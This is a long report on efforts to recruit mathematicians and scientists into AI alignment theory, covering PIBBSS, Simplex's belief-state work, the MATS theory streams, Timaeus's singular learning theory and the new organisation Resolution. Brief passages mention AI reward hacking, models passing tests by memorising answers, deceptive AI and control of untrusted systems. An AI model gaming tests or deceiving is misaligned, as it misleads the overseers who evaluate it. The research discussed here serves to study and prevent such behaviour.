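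PIBBSS therefore contributed time, a collaborator and help in starting an organisation, but it did not introduce the founders to alignment or to each other. The founders might well have written the paper without PIBBSS. It is harder to say whether they would have left academia. Riechers was about to take a job in Spain that would have led to tenure, and he says he gave it up because the research was going well.

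When Simplex first asked for funding, it had two people, $30,000 in committed grants and a seed donation, and it wanted to hire four more researchers. Mahalingam (2025) reports in *Understanding intelligence* that Simplex had a grant from the Astera Institute by August 2025. A paper from February 2026 lists seven authors at Simplex. Shai and Riechers now have their own stream at MATS.

### What an ideal predictor believes

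Engineers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. People disagree about whether such a model has a "world model", often without saying what that would be. The question becomes more precise in computational mechanics, which studies what an observer must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, explain the idea with a machine that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer knows this rule but sees only the digits, and has to work out where the machine is in its cycle. Call the three positions Z (the next digit is 0), O (the next digit is 1) and R (the next digit is random). At first each has probability 1/3. After seeing a digit x, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

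new probability of position j = Σᵢ (old probability of i) × (probability that a machine at i emits x and moves to j) ÷ (total probability of x).

If the first digit is 0, the machine was at Z with probability 2/3 or at R with probability 1/3. It has since moved to O or Z, with those same respective probabilities. If the next digit is 1, the machine must have been at O and is now at R, so an observer who has seen 01 is certain of its state. After 10, the same rule gives Z and O a probability of 1/2 each.

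After both 01 and 10, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case, but is 1 with probability 3/4 in the second. An observer who remembered only the forecast for the next digit would lose information needed one step later. A system that predicts the next token as well as possible at every step therefore has to track the whole belief, meaning its probabilities for all the positions.

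With three positions, a belief is three numbers that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. An observer of another three-state machine, Mess3, can have infinitely many possible beliefs, which form a fractal. Each token changes the observer's belief by a fixed rule, and applying a few such rules repeatedly produces the repeating pattern.

The researchers trained a small transformer on sequences from Mess3. At each token, the network carries a list of 64 numbers, the residual stream, from layer to layer. They recorded these numbers for every possible input and calculated the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to Mess3's three hidden states after the same input. They then used linear regression to predict the three probabilities from the 64 numbers. The resulting points reproduced the fractal.

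With 64 numbers to choose from, a regression might find a pattern that isn't there. To check, the researchers fitted the map on a fifth of the inputs and tested it on the rest, where it still worked. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fractal collapsed to the centre of the triangle. They also tried a machine that emits two random digits followed by a digit that depends on both. Many beliefs about this machine give the same forecast for the next digit. Distances between the network's internal states still matched distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-digit forecasts much less closely (R² = 0.31).

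Many statisticians could have done the calculation, since Bayes' rule and linear regression are standard tools, but the specialists in computational mechanics knew it was worth doing. They had learned to treat prediction as having its own structure, which can be far more complicated than the machine that produces the data. Shai told AXRP that he and other neuroscientists in his area used to treat this structure as a side issue. Without that training, a researcher could easily have searched the network for the machine's three states and missed the fractal.

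The theory did not guarantee this result either. One participant in the hackathon built a transformer by hand that solves the second task perfectly, but no linear map recovers the beliefs from it. The finding that a linear map can recover them from trained networks is therefore an experimental discovery.

### How far the finding reaches

The machines in these experiments had three to five states and two or three tokens. For ordinary language, a full belief would need more numbers than the residual stream contains, so a network would have to compress it. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found one way a network can do this. They trained a transformer on five independent processes whose outputs were combined into single tokens. Tracking every combination of states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, whereas tracking each process separately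 takes 5 × 2 = 10. The trained network used about 10. When the processes were not quite independent, the network still began by tracking them separately, which lost some accuracy, and added dimensions later.

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether transformers use the beliefs that correlate with their internal states, which the correlation alone doesn't prove. The transformers were trained on the behaviour of two interacting agents. The researchers replaced a transformer's representation of its belief about one agent with the representation from a different sequence. This moved its forecasts about 98 percent of the way to those implied by the new belief, though the method did not work for every process. Two of the four authors also worked on Simplex's 2026 paper, so this is not a fully independent confirmation.

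Nobody has confirmed the finding for a model trained on natural text. A reason, according to *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), is that researchers have no correct list to check against of the hidden states a reader should be tracking in a real conversation, and they don't yet have a reliable substitute.

The work's value for alignment is also still mostly unproven. Alignment theory has struggled to define "belief" and "goal". In simple cases, the work makes progress on "belief" by turning it into something researchers can measure inside a network, but it does not do the same for "goal". Riechers described computational mechanics' treatment of agents, which act as well as predict, as preliminary.

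### Whether the recruits stay

Before its first fellowship, PIBBSS was aware of the concern that fellows with careers in other fields, such as biology, might spend an interesting summer on AI and then return to those fields. It wrote afterwards that it had seen nothing to confirm this, but that it was too early to tell. It believed the programme had made a significant difference to 12 of the 20 fellows, mainly because they had known so little about AI risk beforehand. This is evidence that the fellows' knowledge changed, but much weaker evidence about what they did afterwards.

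After the 2023 fellowship, Ammann and Nesic were "positively surprised" by how many fellows remained committed. Alumni had joined OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller safety organisations, or taken academic posts where they worked on related questions. But the organisers wrote this before choosing the 2024 fellows, when the 2023 group was still far from the two-year mark. They gave examples rather than a count, and the examples include law, policy and experimental work as well as theory.

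PIBBSS's second reply is that much of the value may come from a few exceptional cases. On that view, it doesn't matter if most fellows return to their own fields, as long as the programme occasionally brings in a senior scientist who opens a new line of research. Simplex shows how valuable such a case can be, but its founders had spent years on one theory and had already begun applying it to neural networks when PIBBSS supported them. This example supports the affiliate programme more than the broad summer intake. Among the fellows, Liokumovich is probably the closest match, but the latest published information about him describes his plans.

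All 50 fellows from 2022 to 2024 have now passed the two-year mark. PIBBSS could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many still do alignment research and how many of those still do theory.

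## Theory streams in the MATS mentorship programme

MATS staff first pick mentors whose research agendas they want to support, and each mentor then picks fellows to work on that agenda. PIBBSS, by contrast, chose fellows for what they knew and then matched them with mentors. Riechers of Simplex learned much of his machine learning at MATS. The name originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, but theory has been the smaller part of the programme.

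### How the programme works

MATS has published the most detail about its fifth round, in the winter of 2023–24, which had 429 applicants for 63 places under 23 mentors. People applied to particular mentors, most of whom set their own demanding questions, and mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6 to 33 percent. Nearly all the fellows (then called scholars) spent at least part of the ten weeks in Berkeley, with housing, an office and a grant of $4,800 a month from a partner organisation. They wrote a research plan halfway through and gave a ten-minute talk at the end. The median fellow had two hours of contact with their mentor each week.

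Fifty fellows then applied for a four-month extension in London, in Berkeley or at home. MATS accepted 36, based on their mentor's endorsement, their research plan and whether they had found outside funding. According to MATS, most fellows felt they had only begun to build momentum by the end of the ten weeks, and many produced their first presentable work during the extension.

By a rough count, six of the 23 mentors worked mainly on theory. Kosoy worked on her learning-theoretic agenda, Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet on singular learning theory, Jesse Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld on game theory and cooperation, and David Dalrymple on mathematical safety guarantees. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, featured in 52 percent of the final talks. Some interpretability is theoretical, as at Simplex, so this figure only approximates the share of empirical work.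 MATS thought the round had too much of one kind of interpretability and planned to move towards evaluations, scalable oversight and methods for controlling untrusted AI systems, but did not mention adding more theory.

The empirical and theory streams also tested applicants differently. For the empirical streams, MATS paid for a standard programming test, on which 40 percent of accepted fellows had perfect scores, compared with 15 percent of applicants. In the theory streams, Dalrymple asked applicants for their favourite definition of a "stochastic hybrid system" (a model that combines continuous motion, sudden jumps and chance) and why they preferred it, while Kosoy set mathematical problems.

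### Kosoy's stream

Kosoy has a bachelor's degree in mathematics and worked for years in the software industry, mostly on computer vision. She told the interviewer Will Petillo that she began by posting her ideas on LessWrong, then received invitations to workshops, and eventually got paid by MIRI. *Agent Foundations*, the MATS page that advertised her stream, called for more formal preparation than she had started with. Applicants needed to have already proved difficult original theorems, be able to turn a vague idea into a rigorous problem, and know probability, topology, functional analysis and the theory of computation.

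Kosoy took fellows in the winters of 2022–23 and 2023–24, joining the second round at the last moment. The application included at least three problems to solve. One reader later thought they could have written tedious proofs for two of them, but had no idea how to approach the third and wondered what skill it was meant to test.

The teaching consisted of a one-hour group video call each week, a shared chat channel and detailed comments on drafts. Kosoy published a reading list in November 2023. She also gave lectures to that winter's fellows and put the recordings online in October 2024. Before that, a newcomer had to learn the agenda mostly from long technical posts.

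### A learner that cannot describe its opponent

One of the agenda's problems, the "grain of truth" problem, shows why Kosoy wanted mathematicians. Consider a learner that has to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s. It starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability for every possible sequence, and assigns each hypothesis ν a positive weight w(ν). The weights add up to 1. The learner's own probability for a sequence x is the weighted average

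ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x).

If μ is one of the hypotheses, then ξ(x) is at least w(μ) μ(x), because the other terms can't be negative. A forecaster's total loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. If μ is the truth, the learner loses at most log₂(1/w(μ)) more than someone who knew the truth from the start. For a weight of 1/1000, that is about 10 bits, however long the sequence is. This is a strong guarantee, but it requires the truth to be one of the hypotheses.

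Suppose an opponent chooses the digits, can calculate the learner's forecasts, and always plays the digit the learner thinks less likely. The learner gives each actual digit a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least one bit per round, or 1,000 bits in 1,000 rounds. Yet the opponent follows a fixed rule, and anyone who knew it would lose nothing. If the rule had been on the learner's list with any positive weight, the total loss would have had a limit, which is 10 bits for a weight of 1/1000. The rule therefore cannot have been on the list. Adding it doesn't help, because the longer list changes the learner's forecasts, and the opponent then follows a different rule.

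The problem also arises with less hostile opponents. A learner that averages over many hypotheses usually needs more computing power than any one of them, so two such learners will generally not include each other among their hypotheses. An AI system has to deal with people and other AI systems, all of which learn, so a theory that assumes one of the learner's hypotheses is correct leaves out the cases that matter most.

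Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Suppose the learner earns a point for each correct guess, and one hypothesis specifies only that the digit is 1 in every even-numbered round. The learner can guess 1 in those rounds and toss a coin in the others. If the opponent can't see the result of the toss in advance, the learner will be right three quarters of the time on average, whatever the opponent does.

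Formally, such a hypothesis is a set H of probability distributions. Let E(π, μ) be the average reward of a strategy π when the world follows the distribution μ. The most that any strategy can guarantee under H is

V(H) = max over π of (min over μ in H of E(π, μ)).

Researchers then ask which collections of these hypotheses have a single learner that eventually earns almost V(H) on average whenever some H in the collection is correct, and how much data and computation that learner needs. Learning theorists call the shortfall from V(H) regret, and a proof that it stays small is a regret bound. The sets can be infinite-dimensional, so the work uses topology and functional analysis.

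A regret bound would still not make an AI system safe, because an agent can satisfy the bound while pursuing the wrong goal. Kosoy hopes to address this problem with "Physicalist Superimitation", a hypothetical procedure by which an AI system would learn its user's values and act on them. MATS's advertisement also directed applicants to a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism.

### What the fellows produced

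In 2025 Kosoy linked to five projects by her MATS fellows as examples of what a newcomer could finish. MATS's *Winter 2024* lists a paper by Ali Cataltepe and Kosoy on "string machines". Category theorists draw processes as boxes joined by wires, and the paper treats such diagrams as machines that can build further machines while running. Cataltepe and Kosoy proved that these machines finish in reasonable (polynomial) time under certain conditions. Kosoy wants a theory of how learners can exploit the fact that the world is built from parts, which requires a language for hypotheses made of parts.

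By October 2023, one fellow from the first winter had a long-term position working on the agenda. At the end of 2023, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) reported that Gergely Szucs was finishing a project on infra-Bayesian physicalism, the part of the theory that Physicalist Superimitation depends on, and planned to study regret bounds. He may be that fellow. ALTER is an Israeli nonprofit that works mainly on AI policy and has also supported Kosoy's research.

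One long-term position from a first group of perhaps four or five people would be a good result, better than most of MIRI's workshops achieved. But it is a single case, and Kosoy helped create the job.

### Kosoy's recruiting outside MATS

Kosoy was trying to hire before she joined MATS. In March 2022, according to the list of her posts, she advertised for someone to help explain infra-Bayesianism. In April she advertised a position at ALTER for a mathematician with a record of original theorems, and in September she advertised a prize that could lead to a job. She later planned an internship in Israel but postponed it indefinitely because of the war that began in October 2023.

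*Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship* (February 2025) set out Kosoy's most detailed plan. She would have taken two to four people, typically doctoral students or postdocs, for three paid months, including a two-week in-person workshop. Applicants would again have sat a mathematics test. Each participant would have chosen an existing idea from a list and written a more rigorous explanation of it, perhaps proving some basic results. That seems a sensible amount of work for three months. However, Kosoy could not fund the programme and suggested that applicants try PIBBSS instead.

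MATS regarded its mentors' time as a main constraint, and 95 percent of the mentors in 2023–24 said that another fellow would have slowed their own research. In 2025 Kosoy, by contrast, had the time, a list of problems and an established test, but no money for stipends.

According to ALTER (2025), Kosoy's team had become a separate organisation, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), by mid-2025. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked donors on the funding site Manifund to pay for a third researcher, but raised nothing. The team then consisted of Kosoy and Appel and had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, or roughly $200,000 per researcher. So the fellow with the long-term position was no longer listed, unless that fellow was Appel, who had worked with Kosoy for years.

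CORAL's position has since improved. ALTER (2026) says that the UK's AI Security Institute, ARIA and Open Philanthropy are supporting Kosoy and her team until about the end of 2027. Kosoy is now also a doctoral student in the learning theorist Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Israel, where her alignment research is also her thesis work. Appel presented a paper at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory, and the 2026 *Conference Program* includes a talk by Kosoy. Learning theorists who don't read alignment forums can now come across the agenda at their own conference, though nobody has yet shown that any have started working on it.

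### Wentworth's stream

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, mentored MATS fellows in 2022 but not in 2023–24. He studies natural abstractions. He and David Lorell later developed a result that gives conditions under which two minds' concepts must translate into one another.

Two observers watch a bent coin being tossed many times, with the tosses divided into two long batches, X and Y. They agree on the probabilities but describe the coin with different concepts, A and B. Suppose the first observer's concept can be worked out from either batch alone, as the coin's bias roughly can, so that A = f(X) = g(Y). Suppose also that the second observer's concept accounts for everything the batches have in common, so that X and Y are independent once B is fixed. Then f(X) and g(Y) are also independent once B is fixed. Since they are the same quantity, and a quantity can be independent of itself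 only if it does not vary, fixing B fixes A. Anyone who has the second concept can therefore work out the first. If both concepts meet both conditions, each can be translated into the other.

A batch gives only an estimate of the bias, so the full theorem has to account for approximation errors. The proof is much easier than those Kosoy asked for. The difficulty lies in deciding which conditions a useful concept should meet and finding out whether anything inside a trained network meets them. A mathematician who likes well-posed problems may find this frustrating.

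The stream did not lead to a large group, and natural abstractions was still among the smaller lines of theory in Arb Research's count for 2025. Some of Wentworth's fellows may have stayed in alignment and worked on something else.

### What MATS measured

MATS surveyed its 2023–24 fellows at the start and end of the ten-week programme. At the start, 24 percent expected that without MATS they would have done alignment research alone, and another 13 percent expected they would have done it with a mentor. More than a third therefore expected that they would have done alignment research anyway, though perhaps less well.

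By the end of the programme, more than 60 percent named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field. Funding came second and had become a more common worry during the programme. MATS's follow-up on the extension used two surveys, the first with 16 responses and the second, about five months after the extension ended, with 18. Most respondents to the first survey worried that they lacked the experience for technical jobs. Leading AI companies often wanted three to five years of engineering experience for these roles. That requirement must be a greater obstacle for someone who has spent those years proving theorems.

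About 75 percent of the extension fellows had published something, counting papers, forum posts and code. MATS also reports 57 percent for peer-reviewed work, but describes this once as a share of those who had published and once as a share of the whole cohort. So either about 43 or about 57 percent of all fellows had a peer-reviewed paper.

Of the 18 people in the later survey, 11 were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three were unemployed. Halfway through the original ten weeks, mentors had thought that 23 of 56 fellows could get an offer from an AI company's safety team within a year if they wanted one. MATS found no clear case of a respondent who had planned to join a leading AI company's safety work and had done so. The sample is small and the survey covers five months rather than a year, but mentors' enthusiasm seems a poor guide to who will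 find a job.

MATS does not break down any of these results, or its latest alumni figures, by theory and empirical streams. In its call for summer 2026, MATS reported 446 fellows over four years and said that about 80 percent of alumni work in AI safety or security and around 10 percent have co-founded a startup in the field. Another version of the call limited these percentages to people who had finished before 2025, which makes them more informative about who stays in the field.

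These figures show very little about theorists. If one in ten alumni came from a theory stream and all of them left, the overall figure would still be 80 percent as long as 89 percent of the others stayed. Among the companies and research groups founded by alumni, MATS does list two that work on theory, Simplex and Timaeus. Hoogland, who co-founded Timaeus, had been a fellow in a stream on deceptive AI.

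### The theory streams of 2026

MATS now has a separate theory track. The autumn 2026 round began on 28 September and runs until 4 December. Applicants first chose one or more tracks, then applied to streams within them. MATS asked theory applicants for serious mathematical maturity and, if possible, written work that mentors could read. It also warned them that theoretical results often take longer than the programme lasts. Neither Kosoy's agenda nor Wentworth's has a stream in this track.

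| Stream | Question | Main tools or preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (Abram Demski) | When should one learner with limited computing power come to trust another? | Mathematics and philosophy |
| ARC | How can researchers explain a network's behaviour from its inner workings? | Strong mathematics |
| Theory of deep learning | Why do problems such as reward hacking arise in simplified models of training? | Statistical physics or nonlinear dynamics |
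| Simplex | How do networks that predict tokens represent the world? | Mathematical modelling or machine-learning engineering |
| Multi-agent agency | How do agents model, threaten or merge with one another? | No set qualifications |
| Proof systems | When can an AI system prove that its output is correct? | Complexity theory, with some experiments |

Two further streams are closer to philosophy. One is on AI welfare, and the other is on helping AI models reason about questions with no checkable answer. MATS has also offered a stream in London on using analysis to estimate quantities that people usually estimate by random sampling. Applicants need mathematics, physics or computer science at the level of a strong undergraduate, a much lower bar than the original theorems Kosoy asks for.

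Demski returned as a mentor two years after he left MIRI, which shows that a theorist can remain in the field after losing a job.

ARC's stream differs most from Kosoy's. Fellows work in ARC's Berkeley office, meet a mentor for one to three hours a week, and spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about their projects. Most will work on several projects, and some will have more than one mentor. If a proof doesn't work out, fellows can move to another problem in the same office. That would have been much harder for a fellow whose main contact with the agenda was a weekly video call.

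## Timaeus: recruiting through singular learning theory

Three people founded the research organisation Timaeus in October 2023 to bring mathematicians and scientists into alignment through singular learning theory, which already had textbooks, theorems and a small group of specialists around Watanabe in Japan. A geometer could recognise much of the theory immediately, whereas MIRI and Kosoy asked newcomers to learn a new subject.

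### From MATS to a series of conferences

Jesse Hoogland has a master's degree in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam and co-founded a health-technology company before turning to AI safety. His mentor at MATS was Evan Hubinger, who worked on deceptive AI. According to MATS, Hoogland became interested during the programme in how AI systems develop in training, which led him to help organise the first conference on singular learning theory and alignment. Hubinger later advised Timaeus and helped lead its first grant.

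The conference took place in June and July 2023. *Singularities against the singularity* announced a first week of online lectures, open to anyone with the equivalent of a technical undergraduate degree. The lectures covered thermodynamics, algebraic geometry, singular learning theory and introductory alignment, so that geometers and alignment researchers could learn each other's subjects. The second week, in Berkeley, was for research talks, collaboration and a hackathon. Lin (2023), in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, called the connections between algebraic geometry and statistical learning "surprisingly deep".

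Three more events had taken place by November. The organisers of an Amsterdam workshop, *Machine learning, singularity theory and phase transitions*, expected people from several disciplines and set aside the first day for background in each. A two-day hackathon in Melbourne came next, followed by a week-long conference in Oxford. The conference was full before it began, according to *Apply now for the DevInterp 2023 Fall Summit*. Academics came from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan, and the organisers had senior researchers stay two more days to introduce them to long-term open problems.

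These conferences led to a research agenda called developmental interpretability. Its proponents try to understand neural networks by studying how their structure forms during training, much as a biologist studies an embryo. They hoped that important structures would appear in distinct transitions, and that researchers could learn to detect these transitions before a dangerous capability or goal had fully formed.

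Hoogland founded Timaeus with Stan van Wingerden and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel. Van Wingerden, like Hoogland, was a theoretical physicist, and he had been chief technology officer of a trading firm. Gietelink Oldenziel also brought Simplex's founders together. They started with a $142,000 grant through Manifund. Timaeus credited the agenda to Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who worked on algebraic geometry and logic. Murfet's group had been studying singular learning theory since about 2020 or 2021, first to understand deep learning and only later for alignment.

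### Why neural networks are singular

Many standard theorems in statistics assume that different parameter settings give different models and that any small change to the parameters changes the model's predictions. Linear regression normally satisfies both conditions. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet explains that neural networks satisfy neither.

Suppose a very small network multiplies its input x by a weight a, then by a weight b, so its output is abx. If the correct output is 6x, then a = 2, b = 3 works, as does a = 1, b = 6, and all the correct settings together form a smooth curve. If the correct output is always 0, either weight can be zero while the other takes any value, so the correct settings form two lines that cross at a = b = 0. At the crossing, changing either weight alone leaves the output at 0, but changing both does not. Geometers call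 a point like this a singularity.

Larger networks have the same freedom. In a common design, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. Murfet finds this kind of symmetry boring because it exists whatever the network has learned. He is interested in how some solutions have more freedom than others.

The learning coefficient is the exponent λ in ε^λ, the rate at which the volume of settings with extra error below ε shrinks as ε approaches zero. Suppose a model has ten parameters, but near one solution the extra error is the sum of the squares of only eight of them. For the extra error to stay below ε, those eight must lie in a ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to (√ε)⁸ = ε⁴. The other two parameters are free, so they don't affect the exponent. So λ is 4, whereas it would be 5 if all ten mattered.

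A flat minimum also lowers λ. If the error is w² for a single parameter w, then w must be within √ε of zero to keep the error below ε, so λ = 1/2. If the error is w⁴, w only has to be within ε^(1/4) of zero, so λ = 1/4.

At more complicated singularities, counting squares no longer gives λ. Algebraic geometers already knew λ as the real log canonical threshold, and they can calculate it using a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 on resolving singularities into simpler shapes. These mathematicians therefore already have tools that few machine-learning researchers have.

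### The trade-off between error and complexity

A Bayesian learner begins with some weight on every parameter setting and shifts it towards settings that explain the data. After n examples, a setting with average loss ℓ (its error per example) has a weight proportional to e^(−nℓ). Now take all the settings near a solution with loss L. Those whose loss exceeds L by much more than 1/n add almost nothing to the total. What matters is the volume of settings within about 1/n of L, which is roughly (1/n)^λ. The total weight near the solution is therefore about

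e^(−nL) × n^(−λ).

The free energy F is minus the logarithm of this weight:

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

Learning favours the region with the lowest free energy. The first term penalises error and the second penalises complexity. For a textbook model, the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to choose between models. For a neural network, that criterion can greatly overstate the penalty, because many parameters may add no complexity.

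In an invented example, solution A is less accurate but simpler than solution B. Solution A has L = 0.30 and λ = 10, while solution B has L = 0.25 and λ = 40.

| Examples (n) | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 369 | 526 | A |
| 5,125 | 1,623 | 1,623 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 3,092 | 2,868 | B |

The error term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows only with log n, so B, which is more accurate, eventually outweighs A. A's share of their combined weight drops abruptly, from about 99 percent a hundred examples before the crossover to about 1 percent a hundred examples after it. This shift is what physicists call a phase transition, and the theory predicts that a Bayesian learner may go through several.

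If two solutions have the same loss, more data never makes the learner switch to the more complex one. Suppose the two goals in the coin game, which scored equally well in training, had learning coefficients that differed by 2. After 1,000 examples the simpler goal would have about 1,000² = 1,000,000 times as much weight.

The criticism of older theories is narrower than enthusiasts sometimes suggest. One reader objected that singularities do not undermine VC theory, an older account of learning that measures how rich a set of functions is, regardless of the number of parameters. Hoogland agreed and said the criticism applied to the Bayesian information criterion.

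### Whether real networks behave this way

Murfet told AXRP that nobody has rigorously justified applying the formula, which describes Bayesian learning, to gradient descent. The formula also leaves out smaller terms, which could in principle prevent the transitions from happening. A year before the interview, his group had doubted whether the prediction held even in toy models.

A reader raised a similar doubt when Timaeus launched, pointing out that people often say "phase transition" when they have only seen a loss curve drop suddenly. The person who replied conceded that nobody had yet established Bayesian phase transitions in networks larger than toy models, but expected that they exist.

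The first research task was to measure λ, which nobody can calculate by hand for a large network. Edmund Lau, a doctoral student in Melbourne, and his co-authors developed a method that starts from a trained network, repeatedly nudges its parameters with random noise, and records how much the loss rises. If the parameters can move in many directions without affecting the loss, the recorded rise is small and so is λ.

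Hoogland and colleagues then tracked λ through the training of a language model with 3 million parameters. They found good evidence of distinct stages, most of which they could not have identified from the loss curve alone. Some stages were gradual when measured in training steps, so the results only partly supported the idea that stages would be sudden. According to Timaeus, its researchers therefore began calling them "developmental stages".

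A later experiment by Liam Carroll and colleagues comes closest to the invented example above. They trained transformers on regression problems, where the network sees some example points and has to predict the next one. A network can memorise the problems in its training data or learn a general method that also works on new ones. The networks memorised when there were few training problems and learned the general method when there were many. With an intermediate number, they learned the general method first and later switched to memorising. The memorised solution's λ rose with the number of problems, until the solution was apparently too complex for the network to learn. Accuracy and complexity traded off as the theory predicts, even though the networks learned by gradient descent.

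By February 2025, Timaeus had estimated λ in models with billions of parameters. A few hundred samples were often enough, far fewer than its researchers had feared. They said this did not yet show any benefit for safety, and aimed to demonstrate concrete improvements for leading models within 6 to 12 months. Sixteen months later, Hoogland, van Wingerden, Murfet and four others wrote that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet changed how deep learning works at the largest scale.

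### Who came, and from where

Timaeus listed nine active collaborators at its launch. Four were academics (a statistician, a mathematician, a mathematical physicist and a neuroscientist), and the other five were independent or junior researchers already working on AI safety. The first four papers, which appeared by February 2024, had ten authors in total. Four authors were at the University of Melbourne (Murfet, the statistician Susan Wei and two doctoral students), three were at Timaeus, and three were independent when they did the work.

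Singular learning theory brought together mathematicians moving towards alignment, like Murfet, and people already in alignment who learned the mathematics, like Hoogland. Only the first group adds theorists to the field, though the second may have made it easier for them to join, by giving them collaborators who could run experiments.

Simon Pepin Lehalleur may be the clearest example of a recruit from pure mathematics. He was a postdoc at the University of Amsterdam, where the September 2023 workshop took place, and by early 2025 he was the first author of the position paper that set out Timaeus's research agenda. Timaeus's progress reports omit how many people attended the conferences and what those people did afterwards, so we can't tell how often someone like him stayed.

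It is also unclear how much of this was due to Timaeus. Two of the first four papers were mostly or entirely finished before it existed, and Murfet's group would probably have continued without it. Timaeus added paid posts, software that newcomers could use, and people to organise events. It grew from four people in October 2023 to six in February 2024 and eight a year later, when it had about $2.5 million for 2025.

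Timaeus still struggled to recruit. In early 2024 it was paying well below the usual rates in AI safety and expected to lose excellent researchers as a result. It also lacked senior researchers who could lead projects. A year later, it advertised salaries of $70,000 to $140,000. In its January 2026 job postings, it asked for some familiarity with its agenda but no detailed knowledge of singular learning theory, which suggests that by then it needed engineers and experimenters as much as geometers.

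The same vacancies list Murfet as director of research. He was still at the University of Melbourne in May 2024, and gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics for the job. But he had already spent several years on the theory, and the agenda was largely his own, so his move is weak evidence that a mathematician without that history would do the same.

Recruiting this way is also risky, because scientists who learn how training shapes a network may help companies build more capable systems. Timaeus acknowledged this risk and decided project by project what to publish. Its founders also argued that scientists were becoming interested in AI anyway, so the question was when they would start contributing and what they would work on. That may be true of the profession as a whole, but it doesn't show that any particular recruit will stay in safety research.

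### Resolution

In 2024 Timaeus began working with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, partly on whether λ could be used to detect when a model passes a test by memorising the answers. AISI also turned the theory into problems for researchers who had never been to a Timaeus event. In *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda for its fund for outside academics, AISI invites researchers to study whether learning coefficients can predict when a model's honesty will change. It also asks about "susceptibilities", a newer measure of how a network responds to small changes in its training data.

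On 10 June 2026, members of the two teams announced a joint organisation. *Sequent*, by Irving, Alex HT and colleagues, used its original name, which they soon changed to Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, until then AISI's chief scientist, leads the research. Two founders came from AISI's alignment team (Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau) and four from Timaeus (Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi). In *Import AI 461*, Clark (2026) described the plan as a portfolio of under-resourced research bets. The founders expect most of these bets to be uncertain and hope a few successes will be enough.

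Resolution then received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Of this, $108 million is a base grant and $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power is needed. Resolution says the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The total is more than a thousand times Timaeus's starting grant. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, Resolution was approaching 30 staff within a couple of months. The founders want 40 to 80 by mid-2028, at least twice as many as all the active theory groups combined had in the 2025 count.

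### Why theory might be easier to automate

The founders plan to spend heavily on AI systems that do research. Resolution argues that theory makes this more reliable, for two related reasons.

AI systems do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as writing proofs. Theory also provides a second filter for bad ideas, alongside experiments. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are sound, and experiments let through every sound idea and a fifth of the bad ones. That leaves 100 sound ideas and 180 bad ones. If attempted proofs then let through every sound idea and a fifth of the remaining bad ones, only 36 bad ideas are left, and the share of sound ideas rises from 36 to 74 percent.

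The benefit in this invented example depends on the two filters failing in different cases. If the definition of "safe" is wrong, a bad idea can pass both a proof and an experiment based on that definition. The founders say that choosing definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems don't yet have the judgement of the best researchers. They also expect to prove theorems only about simplified settings, so even a correct proof will need experimental support.

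In an interview that Reed recorded in June 2026 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving said he had hired a researcher at OpenAI to test debate with people. Dishonest debaters discovered that they could win with a long, plausible argument whose flaw neither side could find. Researchers first found this problem by experiment, and theorists can now describe it mathematically and look for rules that avoid it.

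Irving is worried about automation too. People notice a mistake in training a model to be capable because the model performs badly, but a mistake in alignment may stay hidden until the model is powerful enough to do serious damage. He thinks the plan is worth trying but is not confident that it will work in time.

### Hiring theorists instead of training them

Resolution wants to hire mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists as well as engineers. Besides learning theory, it plans to work on scalable oversight, complexity theory, agent foundations, philosophy and the "personas" that language models adopt. It promises pay well above what universities and nonprofits offer, without giving figures, but it won't match the shares that leading AI companies give their staff.

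Irving is looking for people who are good at inventing definitions. He hopes the mathematics will be shallow, because a field that needs decades of deep theory won't be ready in time. A good definition might lead to progress in six months or a year. Timaeus attracted geometers with a deep theory they already knew, but at Resolution a geometer's general skill may matter more than that theory.

The founders' reasons for merging also show what they thought the earlier design lacked. They believe singular learning theory might provide ways to influence a model during training, but not the right choices of how to use them, which they hope will come from scalable oversight. They also believe a small nonprofit would struggle to afford the engineering and computing power they want, or the security that AI companies may demand before sharing their best models.

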